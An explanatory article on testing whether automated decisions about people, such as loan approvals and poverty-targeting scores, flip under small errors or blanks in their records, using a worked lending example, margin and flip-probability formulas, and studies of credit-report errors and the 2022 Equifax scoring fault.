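# Testing whether automated decisions about people change with small errors or gaps in their records

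## What a stability test of an automated decision measures

A stability test of an automated decision measures whether the decision about a person would stay the same if that person's data were slightly different. Lenders, welfare offices and employers use classifiers, which are programs that sort people into groups such as "approve" and "refuse". The data these programs use contain typing errors, out-of-date figures and blanks. A tester deliberately makes a small change of this kind to one person's data, runs the program again and checks whether the decision has changed. Engineers often call this stability robustness. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the stability of predictions under unexpected, noisy or deliberately manipulated inputs.

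### From a record to a decision

A record is the set of values an organisation holds about one person, and each item in it is a field. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses a public dataset of 32,581 loans. Its fields include the borrower's age, annual income, home ownership, years in employment and any earlier default (failure to repay), along with the size and purpose of the loan. A classifier combines such fields into a score, which in lending is usually an estimated probability that the borrower will default. Developers fit the classifier to past borrowers whose outcomes they know, so a new applicant's score is based on how similar borrowers behaved.

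The lender compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. The Open Risk Manual's *Cut-Off Score* entry calls the threshold a hard cut-off if the comparison alone triggers the approval or refusal. In other cases, the comparison only prompts a further step by staff. Lenders set thresholds for business reasons. *Logistic credit scoring*, a teaching text, presents the choice as a matter of how many defaults a bank will accept if it approves 80% of applications, or only 65%. So two applicants with scores just either side of the threshold pose nearly the same risk, though only one gets the loan.

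*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case that reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), shows how much a lending decision can depend on a score. SCHUFA, a credit agency, computes the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked to see her data and to have some allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret, and added that its clients make the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that the score normally determines whether and how the client will contract with the person.

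OQ therefore could not tell whether the entries she disputed had made any difference. Someone with access to the scoring system could find out in minutes by correcting the entries and recomputing the score.

### An invented lender and one applicant

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a small model. The lender here is invented, and so are its numbers, but the method, logistic regression, is a standard one in credit scoring. The lender first computes a weighted sum, z:

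z = −0.9 − 0.04 × (income in hundreds of euros a month) + 0.03 × (debt payments as % of income) − 0.005 × (months in current job) + 0.5 × (number of late payments)

It then converts z into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A higher z means a higher risk of default, so income and time in the job have negative weights, while debts and late payments have positive ones. The lender approves any applicant whose probability of default is below 0.20. At 0.20 the odds of default are one to four, and the natural logarithm of one quarter is −1.386, so the lender approves applicants whose z is below −1.386.

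The applicant earns €2,500 a month, pays €500 a month on existing debts, has been in the same job for 24 months and has no late payments.

| Field | Value in the formula | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −0.90 |
| Income | 25 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Debt payments, % of income | 20 | +0.03 | +0.60 |
| Months in job | 24 | −0.005 | −0.12 |
| Late payments | 0 | +0.5 | 0.00 |
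| Total | | | −1.42 |

When z is −1.42, the probability is 0.195 and the lender approves the loan. The margin, the distance between the applicant's score and the threshold, is about 0.005 in probability, or 0.034 on the scale of z. The approval letter does not show the applicant how wide the margin is.

### Copy, change, score again

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a record, made to see whether the output changes. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo, describe the basic procedure in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They make many copies of each record, each with small random changes, then score the copies and summarise how far the new scores are from the original.

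They compare the new score with the original score, and not with what the borrower went on to do. The reason is a simple identity:

new score − outcome = (new score − original score) + (original score − outcome)

A stability test should measure only the difference between the model's score for the original record and its score for the same record with a small error or gap introduced. The difference between the original score and the actual outcome is the model's ordinary error, which exists even if the record is never changed. If a test combined the two differences, a poor result could mean either that the model was unstable or that it was inaccurate.

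If a clerk enters the applicant's time in the job as 23 months instead of 24, z becomes −1.415, the probability still rounds to 0.195, and the lender still approves the application. If the clerk gets the year of the start date wrong and enters 12 months, z becomes −1.36, the probability rises to 0.204, and the lender refuses.

A flip is a change of decision between the original record and its perturbed copy. The flip rate is the share of decisions that flip under a stated perturbation, and the budget is the largest perturbation a test allows. This approval is stable with a budget of one month on the job field, but not with a budget of twelve months. Calling a model "stable" therefore means very little without saying which fields the tester changed and by how much.

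The result of a stability test also depends on the kind of change tested. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models to withstand attacks that use the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes to the inputs do the most damage. The training also protected the models well against other attacks of the same family, but only weakly against noise that corrupts fields without using gradients. A tester who tried only gradient attacks would have overestimated the models' robustness.

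A flip does not prove that something is wrong with the model, either. If the applicant really had been in the job for only 12 months, the lender would want the score to reflect it. Prakash and colleagues argue that a good model's output should barely move under small changes to a record but should respond to large changes in important fields. A model that does not respond to large changes may be underfit, meaning too crude to have learned the patterns in the data.

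### Accuracy, retraining and fairness

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match what later happened. A lender can measure it only for the people it lent to, because it has no repayment histories for the applicants it rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, treats these missing histories as a problem for evaluating models as well as for training them. A perturbation test compares a model's decisions on a record before and after small changes. It needs no outcomes, so a tester can run it on rejected applicants as easily as on approved ones, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes on both versions of the record.

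A lender that refuses everyone is perfectly stable, because no error in a record could change its decisions. On Maurino's dataset, this policy would be right about the 7,108 borrowers who defaulted and wrong about the 25,473 who did not, for an accuracy of 21.8%. Approving everyone is just as stable and raises accuracy to 78.2%, also without using any records. Real models can come close to approving everyone. In Maurino's comparison, a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) reached 80.0% accuracy but identified only 9.3% of the defaulters.

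A model can also be accurate on average but unstable for some people, which is harder to notice. The invented lender might score 1,000 applicants and get 850 of them right, with 20 of the 1,000 so close to the threshold that one wrong field flips their decisions. If ten of those flips turn right decisions into wrong ones and ten do the reverse, accuracy stays at 85% even though 20 people received a different decision.

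Prakash and colleagues found that models ranked differently on accuracy and stability in real data on credit card customers in Taiwan. They compared a generalised linear model (the family that includes logistic regression), a neural network and boosted decision trees. They measured predictive quality by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The boosted trees did best on test data, at 0.778, followed by the network at 0.765 and the linear model at 0.745. Under small correlated changes to the numeric fields, the order reversed. The linear model's predictions moved least, at 0.422 on the paper's measure of volatility, against 0.499 for the network and 0.521 for the trees. Changes to sex, education and marital status produced a third order, with the trees the most stable. Considering predictive quality and stability together, Prakash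 and colleagues preferred the trees.

Their volatility measure is an average over people, so a few very unstable cases may barely change it. They therefore also compute volatility for each person and look at what the most volatile 5% or so have in common.

Stability to retraining is a separate property. It describes how much a model's decisions about the same record change when its developers refit it on somewhat different past data. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) measure it separately from accuracy and fairness because a model can be accurate in expectation but still unstable.

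Fairness concerns how a model treats different people relative to one another. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, distinguish group fairness from individual fairness. One common group measure, demographic parity, compares the rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15, where zero would be parity. Two other measures make the same comparison, one only among people who would repay and the other only among people who would not. A lender that refuses everyone scores zero on all three. A lender that approved all men and refused all women would pass every stability test that changes only income or debts, even though its difference on each fairness measure would be 1, the largest possible.

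Individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, is mathematically close to stability. But it compares two different people, whereas a stability test compares one person's record with a version that a clerk's mistake might have produced. Some fairness tests also copy a record and change one field, but that field is a personal attribute such as sex.

American bank supervisors used to name some of these properties separately. In its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve expected testing to show that a model is "accurate, robust, and stable". Its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, describes testing more generally as evaluating whether a model performs as intended. It mentions data quality and inputs among the things a bank may assess, and allows the approach to vary by model.

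### Why a field is blank

A record can also have blank fields. The lender's formula cannot compute with a blank, so someone has to fill it with an estimate, which is called imputation. How good the estimate can be depends on why fields are blank, known as the missingness mechanism. Arif Khan and colleagues describe the three mechanisms that the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished nearly fifty years ago. Their examples concern job applicants, but the mechanisms apply to lending too. In the formulas below, X is the complete data, X_obs is the part the lender can see, and R is the pattern of blanks.

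Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a blank does not depend on the data, so that P(R | X) = P(R). Maurino lists outages in data pipelines among the causes of gaps in financial data. If an outage erases the income field from whichever applications a lender is processing at the time, the affected applicants should be much like the others, and the lender can learn about them from the applicants whose incomes it still has.

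The confusing term "missing at random" means that the chance of a blank depends only on fields the lender can see: P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). Maurino notes that self-employed applicants are especially likely to lack a complete income history. If the record shows who is self-employed, and blanks among these applicants are unrelated to how much they earn, the lender can estimate a missing income from the incomes of other self-employed applicants. An average over all applicants could be misleading.

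Values are missing not at random when the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the visible fields: P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X_obs). For example, applicants with heavy debts may leave the debt field empty because they expect the true figure to get them rejected. If the lender fills the gap with the average debt of those who answered, it will underestimate what these applicants owe.

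The blank looks the same in all three cases, so the lender usually has to judge the mechanism from what it knows about how the data came in. Arif Khan and colleagues note that several mechanisms often operate in one dataset, and that the mix can change once a model is in use. They also describe missing values that do not look missing. For example, a job application form may have "AL" already selected, so an applicant can submit it without choosing anything. A zero for late payments can also be a hidden missing value if the lender's system enters zero whenever no report arrives. If the applicant with the approved loan had one late payment that never reached the file, recording it would raise the probability of default from 0.195 to 0.285.

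## Why a small change in a record can reverse a decision

The invented lender approved its applicant with a z of −1.42, against a threshold of −1.386. Any change to the record that raises z by about 0.034 or more turns the approval into a refusal. In a linear model such as logistic regression, the size of the error needed is easy to calculate. It is harder to calculate in a model built from decision trees, because the score can stay constant over a wide range of input values and then jump.

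### The margin formula

The lender's formula multiplies each field by a fixed weight. If one field changes and the others stay the same, z changes by the weight times the change. The smallest change in field j that flips the decision is therefore

smallest change in field j = margin / |weight of field j|

The bars mean that the sign of the weight is ignored, since it only determines the direction in which the field has to move. For income, the unrounded margin of 0.0337 divided by 0.04 is 0.84. The formula counts income in hundreds of euros, so a fall of about €84 a month, or 3.4%, flips the approval. (This keeps debt payments at 20% of income, although a real fall in income would raise that percentage too.)

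| Field | Weight | Smallest change that flips the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.04 per €100 | €84 a month less |
| Debt payments, % of income | +0.03 per point | 1.1 points more |
| Months in job | −0.005 per month | 7 months fewer |
| Late payments | +0.5 each | 1 more |

Late payments are counted in whole numbers, so the smallest possible error in that field is one payment, which goes far beyond the threshold. One late payment recorded by mistake puts the probability of default at 0.285, and the applicant would then have to earn about €1,166 more a month to get the loan.

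Errors in different fields add up. If the record understates income by €42 and time in the job by four months, the lender refuses the loan, though neither error would be enough alone. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2015) shows that the smallest combined change that reverses a linear classifier's decision equals the margin divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The fields need a common scale first, or the result will depend on whether the lender records income in euros or in hundreds of euros.

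### The chance that a random error flips a decision

Errors vary in size, so a tester also wants to know how often they would flip a decision. Suppose that errors in the income field follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve, centred on zero. Multiplying them by the weight gives the errors in z, which are normal too. If σ is their standard deviation, then

flip probability = Φ(−margin / σ)

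where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

An income error with a standard deviation of 5%, or €125, gives a σ of 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.05. The margin is 0.67 times as large, and Φ(−0.67) is 0.25, so such errors flip the approval about 25% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10%, they flip it 37% of the time, and with 1%, less than one time in 2,000. The probability never exceeds 50%, because half of the errors overstate the applicant's income and leave the approval in place. If the applicant had twice the margin, errors with a 5% standard deviation would flip the approval 9% of the time.

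If several fields contain independent errors, their variances add. Adding an error in the job field with a standard deviation of six months raises σ from 0.05 to 0.058 and the flip probability to 28%.

Engineers use the same formula to decide whether a product meets a specification. JCGM (2012), the joint committee behind the international guides on measurement, gives the example of a drinks container that must withstand a pressure of 490 kPa. A test puts its bursting strength at 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. The estimate is 2.3 standard deviations above the limit, so the probability that the container met the specification is 99%. A lender can use a recorded value in the same way to draw conclusions about the true one. If it knows nothing about the applicant's income except the recorded €2,500, there is a 25% chance that the true income would have led to a refusal. Other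 evidence, such as old payslips, would change that figure.

The formula assumes that errors shift the score in proportion to their size. Without that assumption, a weaker rule still holds. A decision can flip only if the score moves by at least the margin. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version of this rule for image classifiers with many classes, whatever their internal structure. Models differ in how far a given error moves the score.

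### Trees move in steps

A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every record in the same final group, or leaf, the same score. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes the result as a piecewise constant function, which means the score stays the same within each region and changes only at the borders between regions.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tree that has two splits. The first gives anyone with less than 24 months in the job a probability of default of 0.26. The second divides everyone else at an income of €2,000 a month, giving 0.22 to those below it and 0.14 to the rest. The threshold is still 0.20.

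| Record | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original (€2,500, 24 months) | 0.195, approve | 0.14, approve |
| 23 months in job | 0.195, approve | 0.26, refuse |
| 12 months in job | 0.204, refuse | 0.26, refuse |
| Income €2,400 | 0.201, refuse | 0.14, approve |
| Income €2,050 | 0.224, refuse | 0.14, approve |

A one-month error flips the tree's decision but not the linear model's, while a €450 error in income flips only the linear model's. The tree's decision flips even though its margin is much wider, at 0.06 in probability against 0.005 for the linear model. The margin alone does not show how small a change could flip a tree's decision, so the tester also has to look at how close each value in the record is to a split.

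Lenders rarely use a single tree. Boosted trees, a common choice for data in tables, add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The total still changes in steps, but there are many more of them, and they can go in different directions. One tree might raise the risk score for incomes above €2,480 while another lowers it for incomes above €2,490. An applicant who earns €2,485 would then get a higher risk score than people who earn slightly less or slightly more.

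In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call such a reversal a glitch and found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, the estimated risk dropped abruptly and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

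### Linear models, boosted trees and neural networks

A neural network's score has no jumps of this kind, as Chandra and colleagues point out, but its slope varies from one record to another. For a small change, a tester can replace the weight in the margin formula with the slope at the applicant's record. The result is approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the change grows because the slope shifts. Where the slope is very steep, a tiny error has nearly the same effect as a jump.

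Prakash and colleagues plotted predicted default against the Taiwanese card customers' most recent bill. The curve for boosted trees was jagged, so small increases in the bill could push the prediction up and then down. The neural network had a similar but smoother curve, though its volatility grew faster than that of the other models as the budget increased. The linear model's prediction cannot reverse direction when only one field changes.

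Niewzwaag and colleagues found less difference between model types. They attacked a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a newer kind of neural network), changing only fields that a borrower could plausibly alter. The AUC of the logistic regression fell from 0.904 to between 0.862 and 0.870 under the gradient attacks, and the other two models ended up with AUCs between 0.856 and 0.878. However, AUC measures ranking, so it can stay high even when individual decisions are reversed.

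Hard splits seem to be part of the problem with trees. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) compares ordinary trees with "soft" ones, in which the score changes gradually around each split. The soft trees held up better under noise on four tabular datasets, including one on credit card default. The noise came from variation in computer hardware, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors in records.

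### How overfitting adds steps

Some steps in a model's score reflect a real change in risk, and others are accidents of the training data. A model that has learned such accidents is overfit. Suppose that 15% of borrowers default however long they have been in their jobs, and that the lender's data include 11 borrowers with exactly 23 months. There is about a 7% chance that four or more of them defaulted by luck. A large dataset contains many groups this small, so some of them will look risky, and a tree with enough splits can isolate them and give them a higher risk score. The next applicant with 23 months in the job then gets a higher risk score than an otherwise identical applicant with 22 or 24 months, even though their risk is the same.

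Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, trained boosted models to predict house prices, using between 50 and 500 trees with depths from 3 to 10. They then checked whether changing the recorded floor areas by 160 square feet could shift a predicted price by $100,000. The models became less stable as the trees became more numerous and deeper, but their prediction scores were all between 0.84 and 0.88, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to prefer the smaller, more stable models.

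A common warning sign of overfitting is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. In Prakash and colleagues' comparison, the AUC gap was 0.035 for the boosted trees, 0.027 for the network and 0.008 for the linear model. The models ranked in the same order for volatility under small numeric changes. Jumps in a model's output can also appear where training data is sparse. *Gradient boosting machine with partially randomized decision trees* (2020) shows that boosted trees can have large jumps in regions with no training points. Developers can reduce the problem with regularization, which penalises complicated fits. *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization* (Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2023) made boosted trees more stable by refitting the values in their leaves with such a penalty.

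### How many people score near the threshold

The number of flips also depends on who applies. If errors are small and have the same σ for everyone, averaging the flip probability over all applicants gives

expected flips ≈ 0.8 × σ × (applicants per unit of z at the threshold)

*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), a theoretical study of how classifiers learn, derives the same proportionality for small random noise. If 40 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have a z within 0.05 of the threshold, the density there is 400 applicants per unit of z, and with σ at 0.05 the lender should expect about 16 flips. If it moved the threshold to a point where only 10 applicants were that close, it should expect about four, with the same model and equally inaccurate records.

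These reversals are concentrated in a small group of cases. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each of which passes if its quality index reaches 1.33. They resampled the measurements behind each index 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict changed. The median number of changes was zero, but 7.84% of the verdicts changed in more than a fifth of the resamples, and these were mostly close to the threshold. The pattern, though not the percentages, probably carries over to loan applicants, because it comes from comparing a noisy number with a fixed threshold.

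Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found something similar when they changed the model instead of the records. They considered every set of predictions whose accuracy was within two percentage points of the best. On average, 12% of predictions flipped in a German credit dataset and 5% in a health dataset. At any given predicted probability, a prediction was less likely to flip in the German data than in the health data, but more flipped overall because more people had probabilities near the threshold of one half.

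### When one person's error changes another's outcome

Some organisations have a fixed number of places instead of a fixed threshold. An employer might interview the top 10 of 100 applicants, so the threshold is the score of whoever comes tenth. Suppose the tenth applicant scores 0.81, and a clerk's mistake raises another applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.85. The tenth applicant drops to eleventh and loses the interview, even though their own record has not changed.

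*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) proves that under any rule with a fixed number of places, an applicant's outcome can depend on who else applies. Under a simple ranking, one new applicant displaces at most one person, but a rule that balances the makeup of the selected group can change the outcome for more people. In one of the paper's examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fills its spare places with bassists. When one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and turns away two bassists.

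A test that changes one record and keeps the threshold fixed cannot detect decisions that change because the threshold moves. To detect them, the tester has to rank the whole pool again after each change and compare everyone's outcome.

### The objection that every threshold has borderline cases

A lender could reply that any threshold leaves some people just on the wrong side, so reversals near it are no cause for concern. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) consider this kind of defence in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, under the heading "Life is Lumpy". It is partly right, because moving the threshold would only change who is close to it. If the applicant really earned €84 less, the estimated risk would be 0.200 instead of 0.195, and a lender with a cutoff of 0.20 would have to refuse the applicant for a risk that is barely too high.

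If the €84 is a clerk's mistake, the refusal is wrong even though the line is reasonable. The lender then needs either better income data or a more careful procedure for applicants this close to the line. The need for a line does not settle how much should depend on it. Kolber (2016) argues in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that the law has to draw lines but could often soften their effects, because fines and prison sentences can vary by degree. A lender could similarly raise its interest rate gradually as risk increases.

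The objection does not justify jumps that reflect no real difference in risk. If borrowers with 23 and 24 months in the job default equally often, a threshold at 0.20 is no reason for scoring one group 0.26 and the other 0.14. In an even clearer example from Chandra and colleagues, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, which no cut-off on grades could produce.

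To see how many flips the objection might cover, they compared flips with nearby training cases. They called a flip anticipated if the nearby cases had different outcomes and unanticipated if those cases all had the same outcome. In one boosted classifier, 35 of 258 flips were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated, and 86 had no suitable cases nearby. In another model, 190 of 200 were anticipated. So the objection may cover few of the flips in the first model and most in the second. Even an anticipated flip may be spurious, since two borrowers with the same risk can have different outcomes by luck.

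## Choosing which record errors to simulate and how large to make them

The chance that an income error flips the invented lender's approval is 25% if every recorded income is slightly wrong and the errors have a standard deviation of 5%. If only one income in twenty is wrong, the chance falls to just over 1%. Before running a test, the tester therefore needs an error model, which specifies which errors real records contain, how often they occur and how large they are.

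Maurino formally specifies errors by their type, the fields they affect, the group of records they apply to, the share of that group to corrupt and their probability distribution. The study then corrupts 30% or 50% of the values, usually in one field at a time, but offers no evidence that loan records have error rates this high. These rates are fine for comparing how poor training data affects different models, but a lender cannot use them to estimate how many of its own applicants are at risk.

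### Checking a sample and counting blanks

The most direct way to measure errors is to draw a random sample of records and check each field against a document. Suppose the lender checks 400 applications, including rejected ones, against payslips, bank statements and letters from employers, and finds that 32 of them, or 8%, have the wrong income. The true rate probably lies between 6% and 11%. A type of error absent from the sample could still affect up to about 0.75% of records. The staff should also record the size and direction of each error, because an extra digit distorts an income far more than rounding to the nearest €50.

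Blanks are easier to measure because software can count them in every record. The lender should count them separately for each field, before any program fills or deletes them. Maurino's dataset shrank from 32,581 loans to 28,637 during cleaning, which included deleting every row with a blank. Those totals do not show which fields were blank, or for whom.

### Disputed entries in credit files

People can often tell whether a credit agency's list of their late payments is right, which a payslip cannot show. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, based a national study on this, and its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the design. In the main study, published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three national agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) with a trained helper. If they found an error in information that affects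 a credit score, the helper drafted a dispute letter. At least eight weeks later, the researchers fetched the disputed reports again, and analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, calculated new scores.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
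| Saw their score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

This was in effect a stability test with real errors, and the 5% is its closest equivalent to a flip rate. Lenders use risk tiers to set interest rates as well as to approve loans, so a change of tier is not always a change of decision. More than half of the 129 people had a score change of less than 20 points, and the law firm Orrick (2013) reported that about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100. The FTC points out that a change of one or two points can matter a lot if it moves someone into a different tier, while a change of 25 points may not matter at all.

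Many of the errors were whole accounts in the wrong person's file. In over 80% of the disputes about debts in collection, and about 35% of those about ordinary accounts such as credit cards, the consumer alleged that the account belonged to someone else. The agencies match accounts to people by name, address, birth date and social security number, and they accept a mismatched number if the other details fit well enough. To imitate this kind of error, a tester has to add another person's late payment to the record, because small random changes to the existing figures would not reproduce it.

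A lender needs to adjust the FTC's rates before using them. The rates cover three reports per person, so a lender that buys only one should expect fewer errors. Few people would report an error that makes them look better than they are, so the rates probably also miss most errors of that kind. Of the 129 scores that changed, 120 went up and nine went down.

Some alleged errors were not errors. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had disputed items and had at least one left unchanged. Of these, 31% accepted that the agency had been right, and the rest still thought something in their file was wrong.

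More recent figures on disputes and complaints are hard to interpret. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that monthly complaints about credit reporting to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator, rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. Errors in the files probably did not increase nearly sevenfold over that period. The credit reporting agencies blame much of the volume on firms that charge customers to challenge negative entries, whether or not the entries are accurate.

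Corrections are no better a measure of errors if agencies become more or less willing to make them. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, as the CFPB withdrew from enforcement. A tester who used corrections to count errors would conclude that errors in Experian's files had fallen by about 95% in a year.

### The Equifax fault of 2022

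A software fault can affect everyone at once and in the same direction, whereas clerks' mistakes and mismatched accounts affect people one at a time. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to a later CFPB (2025) order, some scoring models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one, which distorted fields such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The fault lasted until 8 April. Equifax itself found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them received scores at least 25 points too low. The CFPB found that the company had put "test code" into live use, and that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result.

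That March, a second coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but was still removing the duplicates in November.

The states acted before the federal regulator. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) reports that about 51,000 loan and insurance applicants were affected there. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that New York settled for $725,000 in a case involving about 76,000 residents. The CFPB's January 2025 order imposed a $15 million penalty, but it also covered years of poor dispute handling.

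The invented lender could have a fault of the same kind. If its system calculated months in the job from a date stuck seven months in the past, nearly every applicant's z would rise by 0.035. The approved applicant would be refused, and so would about 13 others in every 1,000, given 400 applicants per unit of z at the threshold. Nobody would gain an approval. An error model that treats each record's errors as independent cannot produce this result, so the tester should run such a fault as a separate scenario, with the same change applied to every record.

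### Comparing two sources for income

Income is a field that lenders can often check against a second source, such as a tax record. Software can do the comparison for every applicant, but a disagreement does not show which source is wrong. If the errors in the two sources are independent, their variances add:

variance of the differences = variance of errors in applications + variance of errors in tax records

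Suppose the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of €150 a month, and the lender knows from an audit that errors in the tax records have a standard deviation of €90. The errors in the applications then have a standard deviation of √(150² − 90²), or €120. For someone earning €2,500 a month, that is 4.8%, close to the figure assumed so far.

Independence is a strong assumption here. An applicant who copies last year's tax return onto the form will repeat any mistake in it, so the two figures will match. A pay rise causes the opposite problem, making the figures differ even though each was right for its own period. The lender should also check whether the errors vary with income. If people on low incomes tend to round up and people on high incomes tend to round down, a single standard deviation for everyone would be misleading.

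Records can be linked on a large scale. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) joined credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, though to study who gets credit, not to check what people say they earn.

Surveys give some idea of how often people leave income blank. Verme (2025), in *Predicting Poverty*, notes that up to half of the answers were missing for some types of income in the main American household survey. Some studies have found that people with higher incomes were less likely to answer, and others that both the richest and the poorest were. A loan applicant has more reason to answer than a survey respondent, so a lender's blanks may well be rarer. These figures also don't measure how accurate the reported incomes are, so the lender needs its own comparison.

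### Proxy means tests

Measuring a poor household's income or consumption properly can take hours of interviewing. A proxy means test replaces the interview with a few questions about things like housing, possessions and schooling. Statisticians fit a model to a national survey that recorded both these answers and income or consumption, then use the model to estimate poverty for households that answered only the short questionnaire.

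*Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (Kshirsagar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2017) describes one such test, the Poverty Probability Index. It had versions for 60 countries, and nearly 600 organisations used it. An interviewer asks roughly ten questions, adds up the points for the answers, often on paper, and looks up the total in a printed table to find the probability that the household is poor. Higher totals mean a lower probability. In the Zambian version, a thatched roof scores 0, iron sheets 7, and cement or asbestos 10, out of a possible total of 100.

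When a programme scores households by points, a wrongly recorded answer changes the total by the difference in points between the two answers. Suppose a programme admits households with 40 points or fewer, and a family with a thatched roof has 36. If the interviewer ticks iron sheets by mistake, the family gains 7 points and loses its place. A family with 30 points would keep its place after the same mistake. Interviewers can also add up the points incorrectly, so the tester should simulate errors in the total as well as in the answers.

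The model makes mistakes even when every answer is right. Kshirsagar and colleagues calculate that a rule admitting Zambian households with a probability of being poor above 0.6 would leave out some poor households, though less than a quarter of them. They tested the rule on households' answers to a national survey, with no benefit at stake. Families may answer differently if they know that a thatched roof could get them help, so the survey data cannot show how often answers are wrong in practice or how many families gain or lose a place because of wrong answers.

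A programme can check its records by sending a second interviewer to a random sample of homes. The interviewer can easily see the roof, but confirming whether every child attends school, another typical question, would require a call to the school.

If places are limited, an error in one family's record can also make another family lose its place, as with the employer's interviews. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) study this kind of allocation in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, with household surveys used to target cash transfers in Ethiopia.

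### Who has more errors in their records

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In its pilot studies, the FTC found that people with low credit scores were more likely to have errors that mattered and less likely to take part. In the main study, only 2.2% of those invited from the lowest score band responded, compared with 6.7% near the top. The researchers sent more invitations to people with low scores and offered them $75 instead of $25. A lender that asks for volunteers to check their records will have the same problem, and will probably underestimate its error rate unless it corrects for it.

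Disputes are also unevenly spread, with the CFPB finding them on 2.8% of car loans in majority Black neighbourhoods and 0.8% in majority white ones. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) explains that people with low scores may have more errors, or may just check their reports more often because lenders turn them down more often. The gap in disputes therefore does not prove that errors are more than three times as common in majority Black neighbourhoods.

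In *How Costly is Noise?*, the best-known research on unequal credit data, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how accurately credit scores predict default, rather than how scores change with small record errors. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property and marketing data and found that a common credit score was 7% to 9% worse, measured by AUC, at predicting default among minority and low-income mortgage applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, the score is a noisy signal of a person's true risk, and the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. They attribute the difference mainly to the data, including "thin" files that cover few loans or few years. Fitting a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap.

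Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, later tested a conventional score on a panel of one million households and found that it was again less accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers. But a machine learning model using credit report data improved accuracy most for these groups, so Albanesi and Vamossy conclude, contrary to Blattner and Nelson, that better modelling can help even when the data are poor. The two studies compare slightly different groups of people, because Albanesi and Vamossy knew where borrowers lived only by ZIP code and had no record of their race, whereas Blattner and Nelson had socio-economic details matched to individuals.

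Using their linked census data, Bakker and colleagues found that scores err in both directions. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of white borrowers, so the score understated the difference in risk. But among people who did not fall behind, Black borrowers' scores averaged 71 points lower than white borrowers'.

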